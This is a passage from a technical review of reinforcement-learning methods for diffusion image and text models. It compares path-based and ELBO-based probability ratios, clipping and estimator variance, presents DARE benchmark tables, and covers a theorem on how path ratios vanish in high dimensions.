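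This is zero when the ratio is 1 and small when the ratio is close to 1. Zhang and colleagues saw no harm even with 16 updates per batch, where LGPO finished with a reward of 0.76 and GRPO with 0.66. But they expect LGPO to get worse with much older samples, and they tested only models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters.

Neither study supports ignoring a large gap. Without a correction, very old samples ruined training in the Countdown runs by Li and colleagues. A hint creates a large gap before training begins, and neither making fewer updates per batch nor using a gate that depends only on the current policy shrinks it.

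An experiment could separate the two uses of the ratio by turning the correction and the limit on and off independently, with identical engines. With fresh samples the correction is exactly 1, so any collapse would have to come from the missing limit. Repeating the runs with samples that are 4, 16 and 64 updates old would show when the correction begins to matter. Each combination would need several random seeds, because collapse often comes late and without warning.

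### Scoring the path or the finished image

Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, compared path and output scoring on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. For the path, they added up the log-probabilities of the recorded steps, much as Flow-GRPO does. For the finished image, they used an ELBO-style estimate based on each model's flow-matching error on a noisy copy of the image. In its simplest form, with $v$ again the correct velocity, the ratio is

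$$\rho\approx\exp\big(\lVert v_{\text{old}}(x_t,t)-v\rVert^2-\lVert v_\theta(x_t,t)-v\rVert^2\big).$$

Both models receive the same noisy copy, just as they share masks for text. If the old model's squared error is 0.50 and the current model's is 0.45, the estimated ratio is $e^{0.05}\approx1.05$.

The experiments combined these scores with several losses and two samplers, one that adds noise at every step and one that doesn't. The table gives the final GenEval scores.

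| Loss | What it scores | Sampler | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | Path | Noisy | 0.92 |
| Plain policy gradient | Path | Noisy, with guidance | 0.95 |
| Plain policy gradient | Finished image | Noisy | 0.90 |
| Plain policy gradient | Finished image | Noiseless | 0.96 |
| Proximal policy gradient | Finished image | Noisy | 0.96 |
| Proximal policy gradient | Finished image | Noiseless | 0.96 |
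| Advantage regression | Finished image | Noisy | 0.94 |
| Advantage regression | Finished image | Noiseless | 0.96 |
| GRPO | Finished image | Noiseless | 0.94 |

The choice of loss made little difference. With the finished image and the noiseless sampler, all four losses scored between 0.94 and 0.96. But the table doesn't show that estimating the output gives a better final model. The only closely matched pair uses the plain policy gradient with the noisy sampler and no guidance, and in that pair the path scored slightly higher.

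The advantage of the output estimate is speed. With the proximal loss and the noiseless sampler, it raised GenEval from 0.24 (the score without guidance) to 0.95 in about 90 GPU hours, roughly 4.6 times faster than Flow-GRPO and twice as fast as DiffusionNFT.

Much of that speed comes from the sampler. With the noisy sampler, the output estimate was only 1.24 times faster than Flow-GRPO, because Choi and colleagues needed 40 steps instead of 10 to get usable images. The output estimate needed a similar number of prompts with either sampler, and far fewer than path scoring, so it does help by itself. It also allows the faster sampler, which path scoring can't use.

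Choi and colleagues also found clipping unimportant, but their runs limited updates in other ways, which may explain the apparent conflict with Zhang and colleagues. The sampler's weights were a moving average of the current model's weights, and the loss penalized distance from the original model. The proximal loss also limits updates, because it subtracts the log-ratio from the scaled advantage. Ignoring the penalty on distance from the original model, an image with a scaled advantage of 0.2 gets no further push once its ratio reaches $e^{0.2}\approx1.22$, about where an ordinary clip would act.

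### Noise and weighting in image models

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, argue that the finished image gives a better signal than the path because it can estimate the same policy gradient with much less noise. Flow-GRPO, which uses the path, correlates the reward with the random noise added at each step, and most of this noise has nothing to do with the reward. Methods like DiffusionNFT instead use the difference between the velocity that leads to the finished image and the old model's velocity. The two signals have the same average under the assumptions of the paper's derivation, which include a well-trained old model.

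In a direct measurement on four prompts, with 128 paths each and 40 steps per path, the noise-based estimate had 13.8 times the variance. The difference should be smaller with the 10 longer steps that Xu and colleagues used in training, because the variance of the noise-based estimate at each step is inversely proportional to the step's length.

The weighting of noise levels mattered as well as the variance. The derivation gives each noise level $t$ a weight of $(1-t)/t$, which is 1 halfway between image and noise but 99 at $t=0.01$, very close to the finished image. With this weighting, training with the low-variance estimate became unstable and failed. With equal weights at all noise levels, the low-variance estimate led to much faster learning than the noise-based estimate.

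Choi and colleagues found that the same weighting, which follows from the derivation of the bound, was unstable in their ELBO experiments. A constant weight and one that adapts to the size of the error both worked. So their results show that the choice of estimator matters, but they don't show that the estimate closest to the true likelihood trains best. Using a single noisy copy of each image worked about as well as averaging over all noise levels.

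### Different rankings for text

Results from *DARE*, a software framework for training diffusion language models, are less favorable to the ELBO. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used it to run several published methods with the same settings: eight answers per prompt, blocks of 32 tokens, no penalty for drifting from a reference model, and 16 random samples for methods that average over masks. The table gives LLaDA's accuracy in percent. CJ-GRPO follows the recorded path, while the other methods estimate the probability of the finished text.

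| Method | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.5 | 34.6 | 46.9 | 37.9 | 16.8 | 26.2 |
| d1 | 83.7 | 40.6 | 47.6 | 39.1 | 10.7 | 31.8 |
| Coupled-GRPO | 85.3 | 41.0 | 45.1 | 38.1 | 77.9 | 21.3 |
| CJ-GRPO | 85.6 | 39.2 | 45.1 | 40.9 | 65.2 | 25.0 |
| VRPO (ELBO) | 81.9 | 35.8 | 52.4 | 42.8 | 21.5 | 29.0 |
| SPG (ELBO and upper bound) | 83.5 | 40.6 | 48.8 | 41.9 | 10.1 | 27.9 |
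| BGPO (ELBO-based bound) | 82.3 | 40.0 | 45.1 | 40.3 | 10.0 | 42.6 |

No method was best on every task. The ELBO-based methods did best on code and Sudoku, but some were unstable. BGPO collapsed late in training on mathematics, and both SPG and BGPO fell below the starting score on Countdown. With Dream, SPG lowered accuracy from 77.2% to 59.4% on GSM8K and from 57.9% to 17.7% on HumanEval, while CJ-GRPO raised GSM8K accuracy to 85.7%.

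Yang and colleagues attribute the instability to noise from using too few random masks. This is hard to accept as the whole explanation, because they classify d1 and Coupled-GRPO as ELBO-like estimates with one and two samples respectively, yet these were usually steadier than the methods with 16. The steadiest and most effective methods overall were CJ-GRPO, which scores the path, and Coupled-GRPO, which estimates the output, so the comparison doesn't favor either approach.

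The common settings are also a weakness, because a method may fail if they don't suit it. In DARE, d1 reduced LLaDA's accuracy on Countdown, although d1's developers reported a clear increase. Ou and colleagues' ESPO, which DARE doesn't include, learned Countdown well with an ELBO and only two masks per answer. A difference between two methods in DARE may therefore come from the settings. Yang and colleagues also report no repeated runs with different seeds, so it could be due to chance.

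### Why images and text may differ

Choi and colleagues used one random sample for images and DARE used 16 for text, so the number of samples can't explain why the ELBO looked better for images. But each image sample carries much more information. One noisy copy of an image gives an error averaged over about 65,000 numbers, while one masked copy of a text gives log-probabilities only for the hidden tokens, which the ELBO scales up to stand for the whole answer. If four of 256 tokens are hidden, each log-probability is multiplied by 64, so one surprising token can dominate the estimate.

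The sampler matters too. Path scoring rules out the fast noiseless sampler for images, but it has no such drawback for text, where samplers already draw tokens at random. The ELBO for text assumes a random filling order, which LLaDA's usual sampler doesn't follow. An image ELBO doesn't match the noiseless sampler either, but that mismatch evidently did little harm.

Other differences in the training setup may matter just as much. DARE had no penalty for drift, while the image experiments had both a penalty and a slowly changing sampler. DARE also uses different attention software for generating answers and for training, which could add a numerical mismatch.

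Short outputs would allow a cleaner test. A Sudoku with ten empty cells has only $2^{10}=1{,}024$ partly filled states on the way to a given solution, so running a small model on all of them would give the exact probability of the finished grid. Researchers could then train copies of one model with the exact ratio, the path ratio and the ELBO ratio, using the same sampler and the same limit on the step. The sampler would have to choose cells at random with known probabilities, so that the path ratio is exact too.

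If training clearly worked best with the exact ratio, a better estimate of the output's probability would be worth the extra computation. If training worked equally well with all three, the differences in DARE would more likely come from settings and software. Su and colleagues made part of this comparison by enumerating the orders for 16 blank positions, but they measured gradients and didn't train with the exact marginal.

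### Ratios for very large outputs

A probability ratio can be useless even when it is computed exactly. Xu and colleagues analyze the ratio for a whole path through a noisy image sampler, with the current policy's probability in the numerator and the sampler's in the denominator. They prove that, as the number of dimensions grows, the probability that this ratio is below 1 approaches 1, even though its average stays exactly 1.

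The logarithm of the path ratio $R$ has two parts:

$$\log R=M-\mathcal{E},\qquad \mathcal{E}=\int_0^1\tilde w_t\,\lVert v_\theta(x_t,t)-v_{\text{old}}(x_t,t)\rVert^2\,dt.$$

$\mathcal{E}$ is the difference between the two models' velocities, accumulated along the path with a weight $\tilde w_t$ that depends on the sampler's noise. $M$ is a random term with mean zero. If $\mathcal{E}$ is the same for every path, $M$ is Gaussian with variance $2\mathcal{E}$. The mean of $R$ is then $e^{-\mathcal{E}+\mathcal{E}}=1$, but its median is $e^{-\mathcal{E}}$.

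In a simulation by Xu and colleagues, $\mathcal{E}$ was about 0.01 per dimension. The table gives the results of the Gaussian formula. The last row applies the same difference per dimension to a 512 by 512 pixel image from Stable Diffusion 3.5.

| Dimensions | $\mathcal{E}$ | Median ratio | Chance that the ratio is at least 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 46% |
| 2,048 | 20.5 | $10^{-9}$ | 0.07% |
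| 65,536 | 655 | $10^{-285}$ | $10^{-73}$ |

In the last row, the average of 1 depends on paths so rare that no training run would contain one. Every ratio in a real batch would be practically zero, so the gradients weighted by those ratios would be practically zero too.

The general proof doesn't need the Gaussian simplification. It bounds the chance of a ratio of at least 1 by

$$P(R\ge1)\le P(\mathcal{E}<a)+e^{-a/4}$$

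for any positive $a$. If $\mathcal{E}$ is almost always at least $\kappa d$ in $d$ dimensions, for some fixed $\kappa>0$, then setting $a=\kappa d$ makes both terms vanish as $d$ grows. The proof also requires the two samplers to use the same noise schedule and the average of $e^{\mathcal{E}}$ to be finite, and it holds the prompt and the policy fixed.

The crucial assumption is that the difference between the models grows in proportion to the dimension. On fresh samples, the two models are identical, so $\mathcal{E}$ is 0 and the ratio is 1 in any dimension. If training kept $\mathcal{E}$ at 0.02 in total, the ratio would behave as well with 65,536 dimensions as with two. The theorem doesn't establish how far real updates move a model. Xu and colleagues assume a ratio close to 1 when they derive their training method, and that assumption requires a small $\mathcal{E}$.

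Holding the policy fixed is also a restriction. If the trainer reuses the same images for several updates, the policy depends on those images, and the updates can raise the ratios of the good ones above 1.

Practical methods avoid vanishing ratios by giving up the exact weight. The public code for DDPO and Flow-GRPO, for example, averages log-probabilities over the dimensions. Averaging $\log R$ in the same way would give a typical ratio of $e^{-0.01}\approx0.99$ in both of the larger examples. This ratio is usable, but under the theorem's assumptions it is about the same for good and bad images, so it mostly measures how far the model has moved. Because it is also below 1, the upper clip limit would rarely affect good images. GRPO-Guard, a 2025 method, removes the downward shift and rescales what remains.

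The theorem applies to paths. The ratio for the finished output could work better because it leaves out differences between paths to the same output. The KL divergence between two models' finished images can't exceed the divergence between their paths, but it may still grow with image size.

One can easily measure whether real training satisfies the crucial assumption. Stable Diffusion 3.5 represents pictures 256, 512 and 1,024 pixels wide with about 16,000, 65,000 and 260,000 numbers, respectively. One could train it at each size with the same settings and record $\mathcal{E}$ on new paths from the old sampler after 1, 4 and 16 updates. If $\mathcal{E}$ roughly quadrupled from one size to the next, the exact path ratio would be unusable for large images after even a modest change in the model, but if $\mathcal{E}$ stayed small and nearly constant, the ratio could still serve as a correction.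 A second test with Gaussian data and linear models, where both ratios have exact formulas, would show whether the output ratio remains usable at higher dimensions than the path ratio.
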